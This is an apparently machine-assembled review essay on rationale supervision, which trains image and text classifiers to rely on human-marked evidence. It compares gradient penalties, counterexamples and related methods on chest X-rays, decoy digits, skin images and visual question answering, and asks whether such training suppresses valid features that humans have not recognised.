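# Does training models to be right for human reasons suppress knowledge humans lack?

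## What it means for a model to be right for human reasons

Rationale supervision is a family of methods that train machine learning models on human reasons as well as correct answers. An ordinary classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, learns from labeled examples, such as X-rays paired with diagnoses. In rationale supervision, a person also supplies a rationale, which is the part of the input or the written reasoning that justifies the label, and training rewards the model for relying on the same evidence. Researchers devised these methods because a model can get answers right by relying on coincidences in the training data, then fail on new data where those coincidences don't hold. But the same training may also steer a model away from good evidence that nobody has noticed yet.

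### Three kinds of feature in one X-ray

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Chest radiographs in congestive heart failure*, used 103,489 chest X-rays from 46,712 patients, some of whom had a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. They trained a neural network to estimate the BNP level from the X-ray alone. To find out which parts of an X-ray affected the estimate, they generated altered versions that lowered it and compared each with the original. Andrew Dixon, the paper's last author, described the differences in a post on Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists.

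Many of the differences were ones a radiologist would hope for: a smaller heart, less fluid around the lungs and clearer lung tissue. Heart size is standard evidence, and *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* gives the usual rule that a heart wider than half the chest counts as enlarged. Heart size is therefore a known valid feature, meaning that it bears on the answer and people recognise that it does.

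The altered images also often gained a side marker, the small sign a technician places in the picture to tell left from right. Dixon suggests this is probably because hospital staff used this older, non-digital marker mainly in non-urgent settings, where fewer patients have heart failure. The marker has nothing to do with hearts and would not predict heart failure at a hospital with other habits. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change.

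The altered images also changed tissue around the heart and lungs. To lower the BNP estimate, they added density to the chest wall and removed it from the breasts, which is consistent with BNP tending to be lower in people with obesity and higher in women. A radiologist can see both tissues but would be unlikely to outline either as a sign of heart failure. For estimating BNP, these tissues are close to an unrecognised valid feature, one that bears on the answer but that people do not perceive or do not know to be relevant. They do not fully qualify because medical researchers had already documented both links. Validity also depends on the question, since body fat helps to predict the blood test but may mislead about the heart. A purer case would be a lung texture that accompanies heart failure at every hospital and that no radiologist has ever described.

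### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The marker is a shortcut because relying on it fails on X-rays from elsewhere, so testing a model on one X-ray collection cannot reveal the problem. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, which can arise when the model is moved to another hospital. In-distribution accuracy is measured on data like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on data that differ from it.

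Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, measured the gap for pneumonia. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Sorting the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone scored 0.861.

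They then built training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The lungs had not changed, but the hospital had become a better predictor of pneumonia. The network used that predictor, which raised its score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

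### Why shortcuts and unrecognised valid features look alike

Suppose a radiologist outlines the heart and the fluid around the lungs as the rationale for a diagnosis of heart failure. The outline excludes the side marker, the chest wall, and any texture elsewhere in the image that no one has described. The outline alone doesn't show which of these would still be informative at another hospital.

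Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) formalize this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* by dividing a model's features into known concepts C, unknown concepts U and shortcuts S. They note that when a network extracts features from raw images, U and S are mixed together, with nothing to separate them beforehand. They count a feature as valid if it causally influences the outcome, as C and U do and S does not. "Bears on the answer" is a little broader, since an enlarged heart can be a result of heart failure and still be good evidence of it.

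Shortcuts don't always look like markers, and valid features don't always look like anatomy. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify NIH X-rays from almost any part of the image. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough on their own for 95% certainty. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) distinguish local shortcuts, such as the drain inserted to treat a collapsed lung, from diffuse ones, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. A diffuse shortcut is itself a texture that no radiologist has described.

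People can lack knowledge of a valid feature in two ways. They may see the feature without knowing that it matters, as with breast tissue and BNP. In that case, an annotator can read a published finding and draw a larger outline. Or they may be unable to see the feature at all. Telling the annotator about it then does not help much, because a faint pattern across the whole image has no edge to draw around.

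Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) describe a signal that people can't see in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*. Their models predicted a patient's type of insurance from X-rays with no visible disease, with an AUC of about 0.70 on one collection and 0.68 on another. The signal was spread over the upper and middle chest, and the researchers suspect it comes from traces of equipment, clinical surroundings or paths of care. It might be useless for diagnosis at the next hospital, or it might carry real information about a patient's risks, and the fact that nobody can see it doesn't establish either.

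Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) faced the same uncertainty with mammograms in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. In cases with tiny calcium deposits, their networks used fine detail that lay partly outside the regions radiologists had marked as most suspicious. They could not tell from their analysis whether this detail was spurious or a new sign of disease.

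The phrase "right for the right reasons" obscures this problem because it combines two conditions. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reserve it for models whose implicit rules "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". A rule about heart size meets both conditions, and a rule about side markers meets neither. A rule about a valid feature that experts haven't recognised generalises well but doesn't conform to their knowledge. A human rationale gives information only about conformity, which is the condition a model must meet to be right for human reasons.

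### How training can reward a reason

A training loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are. Under cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives it 0.1. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, in many small steps. The loss doesn't measure how the model reached its outputs. If the side marker predicts the label as well as the heart does, a model that relies on the marker can reach the same loss, and training may well produce that model if the marker is easier to learn.

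Rationale supervision changes what counts as a low loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the classical form:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss grows as an explanation of the model's output departs from the human rationale, and the number λ sets how much that counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. With a large λ, a model can reach a lower total by getting some training labels wrong than by keeping an explanation the annotator would reject. (Other methods leave the loss on explanations out and use the rationale to edit the training images, for instance by blanking out everything outside the outline.)

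For this to work, the explanation has to be something a computer can calculate and compare with an outline. The common choice is an attribution, a score for each part of the input that estimates how much that part influenced the output. The simplest kind is the input gradient. For a model output ŷ and a pixel x, it is the derivative ∂ŷ/∂x, which measures how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted probability of disease by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2. An explanation penalty is a term in the loss that grows when attributions disagree with the rationale, for example when pixels outside the outline have large gradients.

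A heat map shows attributions as colours over the image. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* includes a heat map for a model's finding of an enlarged heart. The map highlights the heart, as it should, but also the word PORTABLE and the side marker at the edge of the film.

### Plausible, faithful, and what the model relies on

A heat map that covers the heart could be reassuring about several things. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two of them, plausibility and faithfulness, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which work on rationales usually measures by how closely it agrees with a human rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model's output depends on. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns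 from human explanations and attaches one to each decision of a separate model. The explanations will sound right, but they aren't based on how the model decided.

Plausibility also does not show that an answer is correct. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scored heat maps by how much of the attribution fell on the chest, and tested whether the score separated true alarms from false ones. For one of their two networks, the score did no better than chance at the training hospital (AUC 0.484) and somewhat better at two hospitals in Hanoi (0.618). The network's own confidence did better than the score in both settings.

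Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no ground truth for what goes on inside a model. Researchers use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output depends on that feature. It is a property of the model, not of its explanation, and one tests it by changing or removing the feature. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms inside the radiologists' marked regions, then outside them, then everywhere, to see how the predictions changed. Dembinsky and colleagues placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds, added shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner, and tested their models on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone. Comparing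 the two accuracies shows which one a model depends on. If a model relies on the coloured square, a faithful heat map will highlight the square and look badly wrong to an annotator.

### What "suppress" can mean

The claim that training a model to be right for human reasons suppresses knowledge can describe three different states of the model, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

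The model may never learn the feature, in which case only further training can supply it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on synthetic data in which they controlled how informative each feature was. In some cases, an easy but less predictive feature suppressed a harder, more predictive one, so the network's internal representation carried less of the harder feature.

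A model may also have learned a feature but not use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for one trained on grey backgrounds from the start. It had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the backgrounds outweighed them in its predictions. Knowledge in this state is easy to recover. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set of images with birds and backgrounds evenly mixed, greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination.

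In both experiments, an easy feature caused the suppression, and no human rationale was involved. The experiments establish that the two states exist and differ. Telling them apart takes care, because finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes deleting the information from the model's internal state and checking whether the predictions change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that imperfect deletion makes the result harder to interpret. It describes a complementary test, which transplants the information from one input's internal state into another's and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

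Finally, the model may use the feature while its explanation fails to show it. An input gradient, for example, measures the effect of a tiny change, but removing a side marker is a large one. A model's output can stay flat for small changes in the marker's brightness and still jump when the marker disappears. The gradient at the marker is then close to zero, which satisfies the explanation penalty, even though the model relies on the marker as much as before. The overseer can no longer see from the explanation that the model uses the feature, whether that feature is real knowledge or a shortcut.

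### Three views of rationale supervision

Ross and colleagues expect that if explanations describe a model faithfully, constraining them to match expert knowledge will make the model's behaviour match too, removing shortcuts. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that penalising attributions changes the explanation more than it changes the evidence the model relies on. Hong and colleagues argue that methods that cannot distinguish unrecognised valid features from shortcuts can weaken both, and so exclude valid information.

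## The view that human reasons remove shortcuts

The case for training models on human reasons starts from the fact that correct labels can teach the wrong rule. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) illustrates this with a parable. A father and his young son stand on a motorway bridge, and the father calls out each time a sports car passes. After ten minutes the boy says he understands, then points at an old red Volkswagen Beetle, because all the sports cars had been red. The father's labels were all correct, but they also fit the boy's rule that red cars are sports cars.

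Developers usually handle this ambiguity by preferring simpler models or by building assumptions into a network's design. They can also collect more data, but that helps only if the new data include a white sports car or a red Beetle.

Holding some data back doesn't solve the problem either. Developers compare models on a validation set of labeled examples that the models did not train on. This set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so it contains the same confound, a circumstance that ties a feature to the label without making the feature good evidence. Ross recounts a case from pneumonia records in which patients with asthma died less often than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, which more than made up for the added risk. A model that treats asthma as a good sign will also be right about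 the held-back patients, since they received the same care. But it would be dangerously wrong if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care.

When two rules give the same answers on all the available data, the labels can't show which is better. The missing information has to come from data gathered under other conditions, or from a person who knows why one of the rules will fail. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* that watching for every confound or collecting a new dataset takes a lot of time and money. They propose that people correct the model's reasons instead. On this view, an annotator supplies a fact missing from the data, such as that a side marker is not part of the patient.

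### The gradient penalty, step by step

Ross and colleagues express such a fact as a mask, a grid of zeros and ones over the image. Ones mark pixels that should be irrelevant to the label, and zeros leave the other pixels unconstrained. Each image has its own mask, because a corner that is background in one image may contain the object in another. An unannotated image gets a mask of all zeros.

The mask A enters the training loss like this:

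loss = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

In this formula, n runs over the images, k over the possible labels and d over the pixels. The first term is the cross-entropy, in which yₙₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The middle term, the explanation penalty, takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each pixel, multiplies it by the mask, squares it and adds up the squares. Unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty, however large their gradients. The last term is a common way to keep the parameters θ small.

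In most of their experiments, λ₁ was 1,000. At that value, a marked pixel with a gradient of 0.05 adds 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 to the loss, which equals the cross-entropy when a model gives the correct label a probability of about 8%.

Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, enlarging the gradients at relevant pixels. They rejected it because even relevant pixels should often have small gradients when the model is far from changing its answer, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also chose not to delete the marked pixels, because human masks can be imprecise and a soft penalty lets a marked feature keep some influence.

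Developers normally choose a number like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. If the validation set shares the confound, this procedure favours models that use the shortcut, and so tends to select a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are roughly equal. In their test, accuracy peaked in that region, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ₁, the labels have little effect on training, and the model does no better than guessing.

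Their best-known experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary small network got 96% of the test digits right. They then made Decoy MNIST by placing a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, from 255 (white) for a 0 down to 30 (nearly black) for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random. Trained on these images, the same network scored 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. When the masks marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to 96%. The masks contained no information about what a digit looks like. They only discouraged the network from using the squares, and the labels were enough for it to learn to recognize the digits.

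In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to the 30 measurements in a set of breast cancer records, so that both predicted the label. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. Models trained with those four columns masked scored almost the same with or without them.

In both experiments, the marked feature was useless by design. A third, on tiny coloured images, is more revealing because two rules worked on the test data. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. An unpenalised network always learned the corner rule, while a network penalised for using the marked corners learned the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the data, or only 50 if each small batch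 of training images included annotated ones. The penalty therefore steers a model away from whatever a person marks, including a feature that works. Proponents regard this as a form of control, since the annotator decides which rule the model learns.

Masks can also save data. When Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, against almost 10,000 without a penalty. (Where no annotations exist, they suggest training a series of models that each avoid the features earlier ones used.)

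### Penalties on groups of pixels and on influence

An input gradient treats pixels one at a time, but a shortcut may lie in how pixels combine. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which scores a group of features together. A classifier computes a raw score for each label before it produces probabilities. Contextual decomposition splits that score into β, the part from a chosen group of pixels, and γ, everything else, by carrying the split through the network layer by layer. The penalty grows with the distance between β and a target that a person sets, which is zero for a group the model should ignore.

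Penalising β takes less computation than penalising a gradient, because β comes out of an ordinary forward pass, while a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient. Developers can also freeze the early layers of an existing network and retrain only the last ones. However, according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), contextual decomposition needs its own rule for each type of layer and may be hard or impossible to apply to networks built on attention, the mechanism that most language models use.

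Rieger and colleagues tested the method on skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign images contain a colourful patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancerous ones do. A program automatically picked out image segments whose colour differed from typical Caucasian skin, and the penalty pushed the importance of those segments towards zero. On test images without patches, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Simply leaving every image with a patch out of training raised it to 0.88. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered AUC to 0.75, but the comparison may be unfair because memory limits meant that Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches and couldn't try many settings for that penalty.

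Rieger and colleagues found a larger difference with coloured digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images inverted the colours. Networks trained on labels alone or with the gradient penalty got 0.2% right, and contextual decomposition raised this to 31.0%. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so an outline could not have separated the shortcut from the evidence. They instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape.

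Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, penalised influence functions, which estimate how a small change to a training example would change what the model learns, and hence its errors. Penalising the marked pixels' influence therefore targets what those pixels contribute to training, whereas an input gradient measures their effect on the current model's output. The calculation needs second derivatives. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, found that this made training slow and unstable, and they had to cap the loss to keep it from exploding. When the method worked, it scored 99.1% on decoy digits, against 78.9% for training on labels alone.

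### Letting a person correct the model

These penalties assume that someone already knows which shortcut to mark. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a loop called explanatory interactive learning, in which the model's explanations help a person find the shortcut. The program picks an example and shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation for it. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts they believe the explanation wrongly presents as relevant. The model then trains on the correction, and the loop repeats.

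Their algorithm, CAIPI, produces the explanations with LIME, a method that removes parts of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. CAIPI turns each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the example that keep its label but have the marked part replaced with something else, such as random values. In a linear model, for example, the output is a weighted sum of features, so training on copies that differ only in the marked feature but share a label pushes that feature's weight towards zero. The method needs no gradients, so it also works with models that have none.

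Schramowski and colleagues tested counterexamples on pictures of clothes that contained the same kind of grey square as Decoy MNIST. A network trained on labels alone scored 97% on the training images and 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised test accuracy to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the gradient penalty. A program acted as the annotator, and its corrections were always right and complete.

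Their main experiment involved real scientists and a confound that nobody had planted. The team took ordinary colour pictures and hyperspectral images of leaf discs from sugar beet, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spot. About half of the infected samples showed visible spots. Hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of wavelength, including some outside the visible range. A network trained on them reached 99% accuracy, which seemed too high for such a hard problem. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, the jelly under the discs, because the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

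A plant physiologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team penalised gradients there. They took the gradients at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map than taking them at the pixels. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, as expected when the shortcut still works in the test images. The team had no test images without the confound, so they made some by overwriting the background. The penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when they filled the background with the average colour of other backgrounds, and from 50% to 82% when they used the average colour of whole images. On ordinary colour pictures, no setting they tried made the network ignore the background completely.

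### The methods on the same images

Papers on these methods use different networks, so their figures are hard to compare. Friedrich and colleagues ran six of the methods on the same data. One of the six rewards attribution inside a region people mark as right. Their results are test accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothes | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no decoys in the data | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
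| Labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Gradient penalty at a late layer | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Reward for the marked region | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |

Every method recovered most of the accuracy lost to the decoys on the digit images. The original gradient penalty recovered all of the lost accuracy on the clothing images. None of the methods improved accuracy on the skin images, the only one of the three datasets with a real confound.

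The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen annotated images, while counterexamples needed considerably more. The gradient penalty also worked almost as well when masks covered only part of the grey square, with a gain of 19.6 points on the digits compared with 19.9 for full masks. For counterexamples, partial masks reduced the gain from 20 points to 6.7, because the altered copies still contained part of the square.

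### A penalty that covers larger changes

Because a gradient describes only very small changes, the gradient penalty can be low while the model still depends on the marked pixels. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this with a method they call R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". It replaces the gradient at the image with the largest gradient anywhere nearby:

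penalty = λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓ f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, ξ is a change to the image of size less than ε, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so only marked pixels change and only their gradients count. If the gradient stays below δ for all such changes, none of them can move the output by more than δ × ε. A low penalty therefore limits how much the model can rely on the marked pixels, at least for changes up to size ε.

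Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for real networks, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the one that produces the largest gradient, while Adv-R4 searches for such a change step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 calculates the range of values each gradient could take, which gives a guaranteed upper limit but overestimates the maximum. They report no results for Cert-R4 on text or on their largest image network.

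They measured success mainly by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. In the skin images, the groups are cancerous lesions, benign lesions with a patch, and benign lesions without one.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Decoy digits | Skin images | Plant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
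| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

These results are the best evidence that the approach works outside planted decoys. They may also help explain why Friedrich and colleagues saw no gain on skin images, since an overall average can hide a large change in one group. But some scores varied widely between runs. On the plant images, the standard deviation was 20.6 points for the gradient penalty and 29.2 for Rand-R4, compared with 1.1 for Cert-R4.

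On the skin images, the older method, a gradient penalty, raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty made the network insensitive to the whole image, not just the masked pixels, so the network also learned poorly from the lesion. Rand-R4 raised the average to 87.3%. An imprecise penalty can therefore suppress evidence outside the mask, even when the mask is correct.

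### Highlighted words

In text, the rationale is usually a set of words that an annotator has highlighted. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training can penalise the gradient with respect to these numbers because, unlike words, they can change by small amounts.

Ghitu and colleagues tested this on film reviews. They added the word "spielberg" to every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then added one of these words at random to each test review. A model trained on labels alone had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%, which means it almost always followed the planted word. The gradient penalty raised this accuracy to 64.7% and Adv-R4 raised it to 83.0%. Rieger and colleagues planted subtler signals in another set of film reviews, such as "he" in negative reviews and "she" in positive ones. On test sentences with these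 pronouns, contextual decomposition raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%.

Another approach uses attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words. The weights add up to 1, and training can penalise their difference from a target that divides this total among the words in the human rationale. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2022) did this in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had written explanations of the correct answers, and training shifted attention towards the words that appeared in them. Accuracy improved slightly on data like the training data and also improved on other datasets for the same task.

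Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) examined this pattern more widely in *ER-Test*, a framework for evaluating models trained to match their attributions to human rationales. Across two tasks and six datasets, this training had little effect on in-distribution accuracy but could bring large gains out of distribution. The best way to measure the match differed between tasks, and even a small number of rationales could help.

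The view predicts that removing a shortcut should improve performance only a little on data like the training data, where the shortcut still works, and more on other data. The same gains could arise if any constraint on a model's attributions makes it generalise better, so researchers also test random and irrelevant rationales.

### Marking what is wrong and marking what is right

The grey squares, the skin patches and the agar are examples of negative annotation, in which people mark what the model should ignore. Highlighted words and heart outlines are examples of positive annotation, in which people mark what the model should use. The type of annotation determines how training treats the features that nobody marked.

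Negative annotation marks the features a model should ignore and leaves it free to use the rest. In the sugar beet experiment, the masks covered the background, so the model could use the whole leaf. The corrected network could still identify infected leaves without visible symptoms. It relied mainly on wavelengths outside the range of an ordinary colour picture, a signal no annotator could have outlined. If the physiologist had marked visible spots as the only acceptable evidence, half of the infected samples would have had nothing to mark. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert cannot be certain what a valid explanation looks like at an early stage of the disease.

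Positive annotation excludes unmarked features if training requires the model to use only the marked ones. The same gradient penalty can do this when the mask covers everything outside the rationale, as when Ross and colleagues penalised every pixel except the corners. Attention works similarly because its weights add up to 1, so more attention to the highlighted words means less for the others.

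Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue for positive annotation because penalising wrong reasons need not teach a model the right ones. Their method shows a network the full image, then a copy with only the region an annotator marked as sufficient for the label. Training pushes the network's internal features for the full image towards those for the copy. This step alternates with ordinary training on labels so that the two goals don't conflict at once.

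In one test, Tao and Shokri trained networks on 50 drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. Training on labels alone gave 58.7% accuracy, the gradient penalty gave 61.6% and their own method gave 77.2%. Their method's advantage disappeared with 1,000 drawings, nine tenths of them from one class. They also found that the gradient penalty rarely beat training on labels alone across their tests. Those tests mostly used small datasets without a planted shortcut, where a penalty on wrong reasons has less to remove.

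Their method depends on the marked region being sufficient to determine the correct label. It was sufficient in these drawings and in photographs of two bird species that differ visibly only in beak size. In medicine, the region an expert outlines may contain only part of the evidence.

Some weaker positive methods require the network to use the marked region but let it use other features too. It can then use valid features that humans haven't recognised, but it can also use shortcuts. On the decoy clothes, for example, it can rely on both the shirt and the grey square. The reward method in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues scored 58.2% on this task, no better than training on labels alone.

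Researchers disagree about which kind of annotation is easier to give. Friedrich and colleagues think people can identify a wrong reason more easily than a right one, while Tao and Shokri think it is much easier to state the right reason than to list every mistake a model might make. Friedrich and colleagues are right when the shortcut is already known, since ruling out skin patches took only one rule and a short program. Tao and Shokri are right about shortcuts that nobody has noticed, which that rule did nothing to address. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches, they noticed from heat maps that dark corners in the images were a possible second shortcut. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that suppressing one shortcut can lead a model to rely more heavily on another.

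Positive annotation removes everything that people have not endorsed, so it can remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but also valid features that nobody has recognised. Negative annotation avoids losing those features only if people mark narrowly. When Ghitu and colleagues deliberately corrupted their masks, shrinking them did little harm, while enlarging them did the most harm because the larger masks also covered valid evidence.

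### How reliable people's corrections are

All of this depends on people giving good corrections, and in the interactive loop the order of examples might bias them. A person who first sees several good explanations may come to trust the model and then miss its errors. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this in two experiments with a total of 713 participants. Each participant saw heavily blurred photographs of people, with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could decide when the boxes were wrong.

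In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were correct for every participant, but the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly spread, depending on the condition. The order barely affected the quality of the corrections. Participants' boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the face area in all three conditions. The only clear effect was on agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images. Participants' own boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 19% if they had seen most of the errors early, and by 24% otherwise. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much they agreed with it in the second.

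Difficulty mattered far more than order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy images and 62% in hard ones. They covered 80% when the suggested box was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Everyone knows what a face looks like, so the study measures how carefully people correct a model when they already know the right answer. It can't measure what happens when annotators don't know which evidence is valid. Rieger and colleagues warn that in that case, wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels would.

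## The view that the penalty changes the explanation more than the model

Rieger and colleagues' warning about biased explanations depends on explanations having a strong effect on the model. Several experiments cast doubt on that effect, because models trained on deliberately wrong explanations often did about as well as models trained on human ones. These results led to the view that much of the benefit of rationale supervision comes from two sources that have little to do with human reasons.

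One source is regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. A network that trains for a long time on few examples starts to memorise their quirks and becomes less accurate on new data. Many extra demands, even pointless ones, make memorising harder. The other source is that the explanation can change while the model still relies on the same shortcut. Training lowers the explanation penalty by whatever change to the parameters works, and flattening a few gradients may increase the prediction loss less than giving up a useful shortcut.

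If this view is right, rationale supervision does little to make a model reason like a human, and it suppresses little knowledge that humans lack. A model that keeps using a side marker despite the penalty would probably also keep using a lung texture that no one has described. Regularisation could still harm the model, but it would weaken features whether or not people recognise them.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

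In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question about it, and it can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, if "tennis" is the usual answer to training questions about sports, the model can answer "tennis" without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

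In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods that train a model to use the relevant parts of the picture. Both start from a network called UpDn, which receives a picture as a set of regions. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to a region by taking the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the numbers that describe the region, then summing the gradient's entries.

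HINT (Human Importance Aware Network Tuning) compares image regions in pairs. If people rate a racket as more important than the crowd, but the model's score for the correct answer is more sensitive to the crowd, the loss increases. Only the order of the regions counts, and the human order comes from maps of where people looked.

SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) divides the regions into influential and non-influential ones, without needing a ranking. Here, the division is based on people's written explanations. SCR penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong answer.

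Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the human scores. In one version, each region's score was 1 minus its human score, so the model learned to look at what people had ignored. Two other versions used random scores, fixed from the start in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CPv2 and VQAv2, which does not have the shift in answers.

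| Regions used in training | HINT, shift | SCR, shift | HINT, no shift | SCR, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
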